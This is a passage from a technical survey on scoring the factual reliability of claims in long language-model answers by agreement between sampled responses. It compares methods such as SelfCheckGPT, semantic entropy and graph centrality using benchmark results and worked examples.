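The non-contradiction rate makes more sense for short answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) takes it from earlier work by Yona and colleagues and applies it to factual questions, where at least 98% of the answers make a single assertion. Other samples rarely fail to address the claim there, so the choice of formula matters much less. In a biography, the same formula would give full confidence to any claim that no other sample mentions.

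Some methods give neutral verdicts partial credit. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counts a neutral verdict as half a supporting one when comparing two short answers. Applied to Vrancken's biography, that rule would give the award 0.55, a little more than the 0.45 for her disputed birthplace. This is a reasonable compromise, but it still gives the same score to an invented claim and a true one that the other samples left out.

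*AGSC* (2026) tries to sort the silent cases instead. It averages the entailment model's probabilities for each sentence over all samples. If "neutral" has the highest average, the method calculates the gap between average support and average contradiction. It splits the sentence into atomic claims and scores those if the gap is large, and skips the sentence as irrelevant if the gap is small. But a small gap can also mean that the samples are evenly split. If two samples support a sentence, two contradict it and six are silent, the gap is about zero, so the method would skip the sentence even though the samples disagree about it.

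### SelfCheckGPT

Early methods already differed in how they treated samples that don't address a claim. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scored whole sentences against 20 samples and tried five ways of comparing them. One measures the similarity between each sentence and its closest match in every sample. Another writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. A third only counts how often the sentence's words occur in the samples. The other two directly judge whether the samples support the sentence, and later work mostly builds on these two.

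In the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model reads one sample at a time and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. The answer is "no" if the sample contradicts the sentence or doesn't address it, so the score is the fraction of samples that don't support the sentence, from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). Weaker models of the time, such as the original LLaMA, couldn't do this task.

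The other version uses DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment. DeBERTa produces a raw score for each of entailment ($z_e$), contradiction ($z_c$) and neutral, and SelfCheckGPT drops the neutral one:

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}.$$

The sentence's inconsistency is the average of this value over all samples. Because the formula drops the neutral score, a sample that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence adds a number that depends mostly on noise. Suppose the raw scores are $-2$ for entailment, $-1$ for contradiction and $4$ for neutral. DeBERTa then gives neutral a probability of 99%, but the formula returns 0.73, which looks like fairly strong evidence of contradiction. If the entailment and contradiction scores were swapped, it would return 0.27.

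Even so, the method worked well on its first test. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as having major inaccuracies, 33.1% as having minor ones and 27.0% as accurate. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the method flags. Random scores would give an AUC-PR of 0.73, the share of sentences that were inaccurate, and GPT-3's own token probabilities gave 0.83. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) lists 0.925 for the DeBERTa version, whose scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones.

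In the same list, a version that only counts single words scored 0.86. So on these passages, much of the signal came from whether the other samples used the same names and numbers. GPT-3 got nearly three-quarters of its sentences at least partly wrong, often inventing whole life stories. Those errors were easier to find than an occasional wrong date in a newer model's answer.

### RELIC and what readers make of silence

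*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) checks atomic claims instead of sentences and leaves the final judgement to the reader. Its interface draws a small bar above each important word in an answer. The blue part shows the share of samples that support the word, the orange part the share that contradict it, and the empty part the share in which the program found no answer. Clicking on a word shows the alternatives, such as other birth years, with the passages they come from.

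To find these alternatives, RELIC uses a language model to turn each claim into a question. A small question-answering model then looks for the answer in each sample, and RELIC groups answers that mean the same thing. Because RELIC uses only the existing samples, a biography that omits the award still provides no information about it.

Before building RELIC, Cheng and colleagues watched five people check answers by regenerating them. One participant rejected any claim that came up only occasionally, even if nothing contradicted it. Two accepted a claim if they found more support for it than contradiction. Another rejected any claim that was contradicted but accepted claims that some samples left out. The participants came up with these rules on their own, and they roughly match the support rate, support when mentioned and the non-contradiction rate, respectively.

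The ten participants in the later user study were just as divided. All considered the number of supporting samples the most important cue, but two would delete a claim that most samples omit, while another would keep minor details unless something contradicted them. One participant kept the phrase "after much trial and error" about the inventor of the plastic flamingo because it sounded right, even though no sample supported it. Showing omissions separately from contradictions helped participants understand the samples, but they still made different decisions.

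Cheng and colleagues also tested the support rate without human readers. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled, left out the irrelevant claims, and compared the rest with 20 new samples.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Average support rate of true claims | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average support rate of false claims | 0.16 | 0.28 |

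False claims mostly had low scores, but the scores of true claims varied widely, as we'd expect if the model often leaves out facts it could have stated correctly. Claims with support above 0.5 were unlikely to be false, but claims below it could easily be true. A program that deletes every claim with low support will therefore remove much accurate detail along with the errors.

They then inspected the 300 highest-support claims that human annotators had labeled false, which should have been the model's most self-consistent errors. In fact, 172 of them were true. Label mistakes like these probably make agreement scores look somewhat worse than they are. The real errors included outdated facts, wrong numbers, and biographies of the wrong person. Others look like stereotypes. For example, InstructGPT consistently said John Estes was born in Nashville, the capital of Tennessee, when he was born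 in the much smaller town of Ripley.

### Asking about each claim directly

A second family of methods turns each claim into a question and samples short answers to it, instead of sampling more biographies. Every sample then has to address the claim, which avoids the problem of samples that don't mention it. The best-known version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

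They first considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it. This fails because one version of the next sentence may describe the person's family and another their profession. The variation shows that the model is unsure what to mention next, which is the silence problem again in a different form. Their solution has four steps for each claim:

1. A language model writes three questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the specific facts in it. The program runs this prompt twice, because three questions sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim.
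2. The original model answers each of the six questions three times, in as few words as possible.
3. For each question, an entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the groups and averages it over the six questions.

This is the same entropy that Huang used to measure variety among extracted claims, applied here to the three new answers and the original claim. Suppose the biography says that Vrancken received the Lindqvist Medal in 1931, and one question is "Which medal did Vrancken receive in 1931?"

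| New answers | Group sizes, with the original claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All three name the Lindqvist Medal | 4 | 0 |
| Two name it, one names another | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| One names it, two name the same other medal | 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| One names it, two name different other medals | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| All three name different other medals | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

The nine biographies that left the award out no longer matter. If the model has learned about the medal, it can give the same answer every time, but if it made the medal up, its answers will probably vary. It may also reply that the answer is unknown. When more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program sets the entropy to its maximum. That seems right because failing to answer a direct question is much better evidence of doubt than leaving a fact out of a biography.

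Farquhar and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better overall than showing GPT-4 the sampled answers and asking ten times whether the original was true, although that method did slightly better once the program had discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims.

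Neither of those alternatives counts support in resampled biographies, so the experiment doesn't show that questions work better than counting. Zhao and colleagues later found that semantic entropy outperformed a SelfCheckGPT-style score on long answers from newer models.

#### What the questions add

Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors is how the questions are written. A question like "What did Vrancken do in 1931?" has many true answers, so the entropy is high even if the model knows about the medal. "Which medal did Vrancken receive in 1931?" is more precise, but it assumes she received one. Differences in detail between answers can also cause errors. In one of their tests on short answers, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly rated the model as uncertain.

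The new answers also aren't completely independent of the old one. Each prompt includes the biography up to that point, which gives context for the question but could carry an earlier mistake into the new answers.

Entropy has a further weakness as a score for a single claim: it measures how much the answers vary, regardless of which group the claim belongs to. If two new answers agree with the claim and one doesn't, the group sizes are 3 and 1. If all three new answers agree on a different medal, the sizes are still 3 and 1, and the entropy is again 0.56. The support rate is 2/3 in the first case and 0 in the second. A developer who wants to remove false claims would rather use the size of the claim's own group, as some later methods do.

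Question resampling also requires many model calls. A biography with 30 claims needs 60 prompts to write questions and 540 short answers, plus the comparisons between answers. Counting support needs ten more biographies, which are reused for every claim, and 300 judgements. Each short answer takes little compute, and a developer could ask fewer questions, but this is a lot of work for one paragraph. It is easier to justify when building training data, and Tian and colleagues use a form of question resampling to do that.

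### Using the links between claims

Another way to improve on plain counts is to get more information from the same samples. With five samples, the support rate has only six possible values, so many claims tie. Graph Uncertainty, a method Jiang, Ruan and colleagues introduce in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, breaks these ties by looking at which claims appear together.

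The program collects the claims from several responses and merges those with the same meaning. It then builds a graph whose points are responses and claims, with a line joining each response to every claim it supports. The number of lines at a claim, called its degree centrality, is the number of responses that support it. Dividing this number by the total number of responses gives the support rate, so counting is the simplest measure on this graph.

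Closeness centrality also takes the rest of the graph into account. For a claim $c$ in a connected graph with $n$ points,

$$\text{closeness}(c) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{u} d(c,u)},$$

where $d(c,u)$ is the smallest number of lines between $c$ and another point $u$. It is high when a claim is only a few steps from everything else. (The researchers use a version that also works when the graph falls into separate pieces.)

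Suppose four responses about Vrancken support five claims between them:

| Claim | Supporting responses | Support rate | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| She was born in Ghent | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| She studied in Leuven | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| She taught in Oslo | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The medal and the Oslo post are each supported by one response, so counting support gives them the same score. But the response that mentions the medal also contains the widely supported claims about Ghent and Leuven, which puts the medal closer to the rest of the graph. Its distances to the other eight points add up to 20, compared with 24 for the Oslo post.

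The idea is that a rare claim deserves more trust when it comes from a response that otherwise agrees with the others. This recovers some, but not all, of the information lost when other responses don't mention the claim. Response 4 may be unreliable, or it may have left out Ghent and Leuven only because it is short. Closeness lowers the score of the Oslo post in both cases.

#### How much closeness helps

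Jiang and colleagues compared the two measures on claims about people from FActScore, subjects from PopQA (a set of questions that covers many obscure topics), and Natural Questions, which collects real search queries. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims using Wikipedia. These are the results with ten responses, where AUC-PR measures how well each method finds false claims:

| Dataset | Model | AUROC, counting | AUROC, closeness | AUC-PR, counting | AUC-PR, closeness |
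|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.756 | 0.859 |
| FActScore | GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| FActScore | Llama-3-70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.761 | 0.850 |
| PopQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.721 | 0.774 |
| PopQA | GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.693 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-70B | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.652 | 0.713 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.683 | 0.682 | 0.380 | 0.408 |
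| Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-70B | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.353 | 0.403 |

On FActScore and PopQA, closeness raised AUROC by about 0.03 on average and AUC-PR by about 0.08. With five responses, it had a higher AUROC than counting did with ten, for all three models on both datasets, so using the graph can help more than doubling the number of samples. False claims also tended to lie further from other claims than true ones did, which fits the explanation above.

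The gains in AUROC nearly vanish on Natural Questions. This could be noise, since the researchers report that their automatic labels were less reliable there. But they also chose closeness after trying four graph measures on the other two datasets, so its true advantage on a new kind of question may be smaller than in the headline results. Using a graph doesn't guarantee an improvement, either. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality had a lower AUROC than plain counting in every setting, and PageRank (the measure behind Google's original search ranking) was lower in most.

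SeSE applies a more elaborate measure to the same kind of graph. It arranges the responses and claims into nested groups and scores each claim by how hard it is to reach on a random walk. Claims in the densely connected core count as more certain. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 7,407 claims from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. SeSE reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 and worked best with nine or ten samples. The main comparison doesn't include closeness, so it's unclear whether the added complexity is justified. The results do suggest that agreement remains informative for models much newer than GPT-4.

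#### Writing a new answer from the graph

Jiang and colleagues also used the scores to write better answers. Their program collects the claims from five responses, drops those whose closeness falls below a threshold, and has a language model combine the rest into one paragraph. Raising the threshold increases factual precision but leaves fewer claims.

This was tested with GPT-3.5 on 180 people from FActScore. Filtering by agreement raised factual precision by up to 18% over ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Closeness improved precision by 2 to 4% over the other ways of scoring claims. The difference was largest when a developer required high precision. At 95% precision, closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative. Closeness also produces fewer ties, so the developer can set the threshold more finely.

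Part of the benefit comes from pooling claims, which lets the new answer include a fact that the original one left out. In a comparison using plain counts for both methods, pooling did better than filtering a single answer for long outputs, but filtering reached a higher peak precision. Pooling also takes more computation, since the program has to merge the claims and check each one against every response. It reintroduces the risk of combining two people with the same name, because the claims in the final paragraph may never have appeared together in one response.

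## How well agreement predicts truth

The most direct test of agreement scores compares several of them on the same answers. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-4-Maverick write 500 biographies each and answer 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They sampled ten more answers to each prompt and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to check the claims against Wikipedia.

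Plain entailment, the simplest score, is the support rate computed with an entailment model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The table compares its AUROC with those of the best graph measure, the best method that uses questions about claims, and the best method that scores whole sentences.

| Topic | Model | Plain entailment | Best graph measure | Best question method | Best sentence method |
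|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 |
| People | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 |
| People | GPT-4o-mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| People | GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| People | Llama-4 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
| Science and geography | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Science and geography | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
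| Science and geography | GPT-4o-mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Science and geography | GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| Science and geography | Llama-4 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 |

Graph measures never beat plain entailment by more than 0.009, although Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for closeness. One possible reason is that much of that advantage came from breaking ties, which are common with simple counts but rare with averaged probabilities. With ten samples, a graph also adds about 31 language-model calls per answer, compared with about 11 for plain entailment.

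The results also suggest that samples that don't mention a claim should count against it. Plain entailment, which counts them this way, did better in all ten settings than the two formulas that don't. On GPT-4o's biographies, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the formula that ignores these samples and 0.63 for non-contradiction.

Question-based methods did much worse than Farquhar and colleagues' results would suggest. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the small size of their claims. "Katherine Ryan was an actor", for example, is hard to turn into a good question. "What was her profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and writer, and "Was she an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units and asked six questions per claim instead of one.

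Claim-level methods do better than sentence-level methods in every row, but the results aren't quite comparable because the methods sort different items. A sentence in these answers contains about five claims.

All the methods did worse on science and geography. The prompts on those topics are requests for "some facts", which probably leaves each sample freer to choose different ones, so more true claims are missing from the other samples.

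### What these scores are good enough for

An AUROC near 0.8 is useful, but the scores of true and false claims still overlap a lot. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, factual precision rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

Increasing the number of further answers from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five added less than 0.01.

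The scores are less reliable as probabilities than as rankings. Plain entailment had an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies. PageRank's error was between 0.63 and 0.78, even though it ranked claims fairly well. The PageRank values of all the points in a graph add up to 1, so each claim gets a tiny score that, read as a probability, would mean the claim is almost certainly false. A developer could still use such a score to decide which claims to cut first, but shouldn't show it to a reader.

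It's also unclear whether a cut-off chosen on one topic works on another. Bouchard and colleagues report that cut-offs transfer well for Llama-4. With plain entailment, a cut-off tuned on science and geography had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.812 on biographies, close to the 0.840 of one tuned on biographies. But about 69% of the claims in those biographies were true, so keeping every claim would also score about 0.81. On F1, the borrowed cut-off was no better than not filtering, so it seems worthwhile to check some claims from the new topic by hand.

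### Asking the model to rate its own claims

An alternative that takes much less compute is to show the model one of its claims and ask how sure it is. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared this with the support rate for seven open models on biographies, LongFact, and WildHallu (entities from real chatbot conversations). GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia and Google Search. Each cell gives the AUROC of the support rate, followed by that of the model's own rating from 0 to 10.

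| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.831 / 0.711 | 0.773 / 0.669 | 0.820 / 0.798 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.825 / 0.732 | 0.737 / 0.742 | 0.783 / 0.812 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.819 / 0.650 | 0.801 / 0.679 | 0.813 / 0.681 |
| Mistral-8x7B | 0.798 / 0.708 | 0.763 / 0.726 | 0.778 / 0.729 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.838 / 0.642 | 0.819 / 0.626 | 0.825 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2-57B | 0.823 / 0.693 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.817 / 0.772 |
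| Qwen2-72B | 0.834 / 0.716 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 0.777 / 0.792 |

Agreement predicts truth clearly better than self-rating on biographies. Elsewhere its lead shrinks as models grow, and self-rating predicts slightly better for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Self-rating improves with model size, as expected, since it depends on the model's ability to judge a statement. Agreement gets a little worse with size on LongFact and WildHallu in all three model families.

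Even with the newer models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, stated confidence predicted truth less well than plain entailment in every case. Its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies and 0.58 to 0.65 on the other topics. The two studies used different prompts and topics, so model size alone doesn't determine which method works better.

Using both signals works better than using either. For Llama-3-8B, a simple weighted average of support rate and self-rating raised AUROC on WildHallu from 0.820 to 0.870. The study's best variant, which reached 0.883, also takes account of how far the two scores disagree. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores and $\alpha$ is the usual weight, its formula simplifies to

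$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma (A-B)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.1. The last term lowers confidence when the signals conflict. Combining two kinds of self-rating didn't help in the same way, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes. Since a rating takes only one short call per claim, adding it to an agreement score is good value.

Agreement's advantage on factual questions also appears in older work that scored whole answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, proposed four ways to measure how similar two long answers are. In one, a language model rates the answers as wholes. The other three count how many sentences, factual claims or named entities from one answer appear in the other. The main experiment used only the measure that suited each task, so it doesn't show which is best.

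Huang and colleagues compared agreement with self-assessment. Averaged over five models, agreement correlated with answer quality at 0.47 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, compared with 0.16 for self-assessment. On questions with lists of names as answers, the correlations were 0.39 for agreement and 0.22 for self-assessment. Self-assessment correlated slightly better on explanations for lay readers (0.27 to 0.25) and on news summaries (0.19 to 0.16). They suggest that agreement is harder to define when there are many good ways to answer.

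### Noise in the truth labels

All these results depend on labels that are partly wrong. An extractor may distort a claim, Wikipedia may omit a true fact, and the language model that checks the claim may misread the evidence. To test how much the labels depend on the choice of checker, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o re-mark samples of claims and sentences, half of which Gemini-2.5-Flash had marked correct and half incorrect. The two models' labels matched for 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences.

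Random label errors make every method look worse. Suppose half of the claims are true and the checker gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random. A method with a true AUROC of $A$ would then appear to score $0.8A + 0.1$, so 0.85 would become 0.78 and a perfect method would score 0.90.

Systematic errors by the checker can favour one method over another. If the checker shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer, it marks a repeated false claim as true, which makes agreement look more accurate than it is. Checkers also mark true claims as false, which makes agreement look less accurate. When Cheng and colleagues re-checked high-support claims that had been marked false, more than half were true.

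Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid these problems with a benchmark called SALT. A program generates each question along with its only correct answer, which is long and has many parts. The six main tasks are:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product (a large matrix made by multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another)
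- predicting the output of a Python function
- working out which variables are true from a set of logical formulas
- writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence
- listing, in order, every word of a certain category in a passage.

Each matrix entry, DNA letter or listed word is an atom, and each matrix row is a larger unit called a line. An atom counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer at that position, so scoring doesn't need a claim extractor or a model that judges truth. Models can't have memorised the answers because a program can always generate new questions.

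#### Which methods hold up

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. The main experiments covered two kinds of confidence: scores computed from token probabilities, and confidence that the model states in words or numbers. They didn't cover resampling, so SALT's main results aren't direct evidence about agreement scores.

Token probabilities beat stated confidence for both ranking and calibration. Summing the log probabilities of the tokens gave the best ranking, while the maximum token probability was narrowly best for calibration. Sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the observed accuracy in its bin improved calibration further but made the ranking worse, because binning gave many different scores the same value.

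Even the better methods were poor at identifying individual wrong atoms. Within one answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Ranking was significantly better for lines than for atoms, whereas Bouchard and colleagues found better results for claims than for sentences. These results are compatible because the first concerns token probabilities on calculations and the second concerns agreement on facts, but they show that smaller units aren't always easier to score.

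Amit and colleagues also separate two versions of AUROC. The pooled version compares units across all answers, so a method can do well just by giving low scores to everything in a hard answer. The other compares only units within the same answer, which is the relevant test for a program that edits a single biography. The claim-level AUROCs in the tables above appear to be pooled, so they may overstate how well agreement finds the false claims in one biography.

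Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning, which came from either prompts asking for step-by-step work or special training. Reasoning raised precision by 78% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23%. The models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence scores were worse at identifying the mistakes that remained. We shouldn't apply these figures directly to biographies, because a slip in a long multiplication is a different kind of error from a gap in a model's knowledge.

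### False claims that every sample repeats

Better labels wouldn't help with an error the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such self-consistent errors in short answers. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. When the first answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing as that answer, and inconsistent if any differed in meaning.

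They did this for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

This pattern makes agreement less useful even if a model improves overall. Suppose that on 100 questions, a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 8 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones. The large model makes fewer than half as many errors, but agreement would miss 10 of its 18, compared with 10 of the small model's 40. This may be why agreement was slightly less accurate for the larger models on LongFact and WildHallu.

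Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are average AUROCs over four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of several samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
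| The same, plus another model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors don't vary between samples, so their entropy is as low as possible, while some correct answers vary a little and look less certain. The other methods' results are more informative because those methods don't rely on variation, yet they also did worse on these errors. A model's repeated errors therefore resemble its knowledge in several ways.

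A different model can help catch repeated errors because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error across its samples. This suggests using a second model or a search engine to check the claims with the highest agreement, not only those with low agreement.

#### How far this applies to long answers

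Both sets of questions call for a short answer. In long text such as a biography, a false detail that most samples leave out gets a low support rate, so self-consistent errors are likely to be about facts that almost every sample mentions, such as a profession or a birthplace. Fewer errors would also pass the strict test of 16 matching answers at a temperature of 1, which many long-form studies use, than at the low temperature used for these questions.

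*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether they vary between samples and whether the model gives their tokens a high probability. The table shows which methods should be able to detect each type. In the table, a "judge" is another language model that checks the answer.

| | Different answers each time | Same answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement or a judge | Entrenched: only a judge with independent training |
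| Low token probability | Confabulation: agreement, token probabilities or a judge | Knotted: token probabilities or a judge |

Self-consistent errors fall in the right-hand column, and the entrenched ones are the hardest to catch. Chauhan's results suggest that how common they are depends on the topic as well as the model. On TriviaQA, the best agreement method had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the best AUROC was 0.67 for Llama and 0.77 to 0.79 for the two stronger models. A strong model's few remaining errors on familiar trivia may be mostly misconceptions, while on obscure subjects it still makes guesses that vary from sample to sample.

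For both stronger models, agreement became no better than chance at predicting truth when questions had no known answer. Token probabilities and judges did only slightly better, because the models confidently repeated made-up answers that the judges couldn't check.

These experiments also used short answers. Chauhan suggests sorting each claim in a long answer separately but leaves testing this to later work. Sorting claims separately would require matching claims that are worded differently across samples and deciding which tokens to use when calculating each claim's probability.

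### False claims that lead to more false claims

Claims in a biography aren't independent, because the model generates each one based on the text before it. For example, a model might write ten biographies of Teodor Lasky, an imaginary bridge engineer, and wrongly call him a composer in seven. In six of those seven, it also writes that he studied at a conservatory, and in four it names his first symphony.

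The conservatory claim has a support rate of 0.6, but the six samples that support it all contain the same earlier mistake of calling the subject a composer, so they aren't independent evidence. Most composers studied music somewhere, and the score mostly reflects how well a conservatory fits a composer's biography. A program that keeps claims with majority support would keep both the false profession and the false education.

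*IUQ* (short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) tries to detect this by questioning the model about each claim outside the biography. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several biographies, usually five, and splits them into claims.
2. For each claim, the model writes up to three short questions and answers each several times in a new session, without seeing the biography.
3. The model estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the biography. The claim's faithfulness, $F$, is 1 minus the average contradiction.
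4. The method combines the claim's support rate with a penalty for its own unfaithfulness and that of earlier claims.

The penalty for claim $c_i$ is

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda(i-j)},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how fast the effect of an earlier claim fades. Suppose Lasky's profession has a faithfulness of 0.2, the claims after it have 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty is then 0.80 for the profession, 0.49 for the next claim and 0.29 for the one after that. (As printed, the final formula multiplies this penalty by the support rate and treats the product as uncertainty. That would make a claim with no support look certain, so the actual calculation is presumably different.)

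In the motivating example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents the rest of the biography to match. The sampled biographies are very similar, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession. The researchers conclude that models make up facts to keep a text coherent. Average faithfulness on biographies ranged from 0.68 for Mistral to 0.93 for GPT-4o, and it was above 0.9 for every model on the more familiar topics of LongFact. These figures show that models often contradict their own biographies, but they don't prove that coherence is the reason, because a model that is guessing would also contradict itself.

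The method modestly improved average AUROC across six models, from 0.833 for the support rate alone to 0.864 on biographies, and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. In a separate test on biographies with four of the models, most of the gain came from asking questions, which raised the average from 0.825 to 0.849. Passing doubt on to later claims then raised it to 0.856.

Claims may still depend on each other even though passing on doubt had only a weak effect, because the formula penalises whatever comes next, whether or not it depends on the doubtful claim. If a biography mentions Lasky's birthplace straight after his profession, the birthplace gets a larger penalty than the symphony three sentences later, even though the symphony has more to do with his profession. A method that worked out which claims depend on each other might gain more, but it would add another step that could go wrong.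 The questions already take a lot of computation. For GPT-4o, 4,759 biography claims led to 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers.

#### Earlier errors can cause later ones

SALT provides more direct evidence that mistakes spread. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right. That figure may overstate the effect, because skipping one item puts every later item in the wrong position, and because hard questions produce more errors both early and late.

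Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task in which they either corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones in a model's partial answer, then had the model write the next letter again. Each DNA letter has a fixed partner, so an earlier mistake is no logical reason for a later one. Even so, corrupting earlier letters made the next one less likely to be right. Fixing mistakes made it more likely to be right, but the effect was smaller. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

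Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it appeared within the first 67 letters. This suggests that a false claim can make later claims less reliable even when they are about something else, though the strength of the effect may differ in a biography.

Ordinary long answers also get less accurate as they go on, as Min and colleagues' biographies showed. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found the same with newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3-Opus. But in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, average agreement was lowest in the middle of an answer, where samples choose different details, and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that closing statements such as "she made a significant impact in her field" appear in many samples. High agreement near the end may therefore come partly from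 claims that contain little information.

This dependence is another reason to edit linked claims together. A program that removes the claim that Lasky was a composer should also review the claims about the conservatory and the symphony, even if they score high enough to keep.

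## Removing, hedging or generalising weak claims without training

Once a program has found a weak claim, it can delete the claim, hedge it or make it vaguer. Suppose the original answer said Sunniva Tarvold was born in 1871, and the ten further answers give her birth year as 1865, 1868, 1868, 1869, 1871, 1871, 1873, 1875, 1878 and 1880. Only two of the ten agree with the original answer.

| Action | Resulting text |
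|---|---|
| Delete | "Sunniva Tarvold was a Norwegian botanist." |
| Hedge | "Sunniva Tarvold, possibly born in 1871, was a Norwegian botanist." |
| Generalise | "Sunniva Tarvold, born in the second half of the nineteenth century, was a Norwegian botanist." |

None of these methods requires changing the model. They all need additional samples or some other confidence score, and a language model usually has to rewrite the text at the end.

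### Deleting claims and merging the rest

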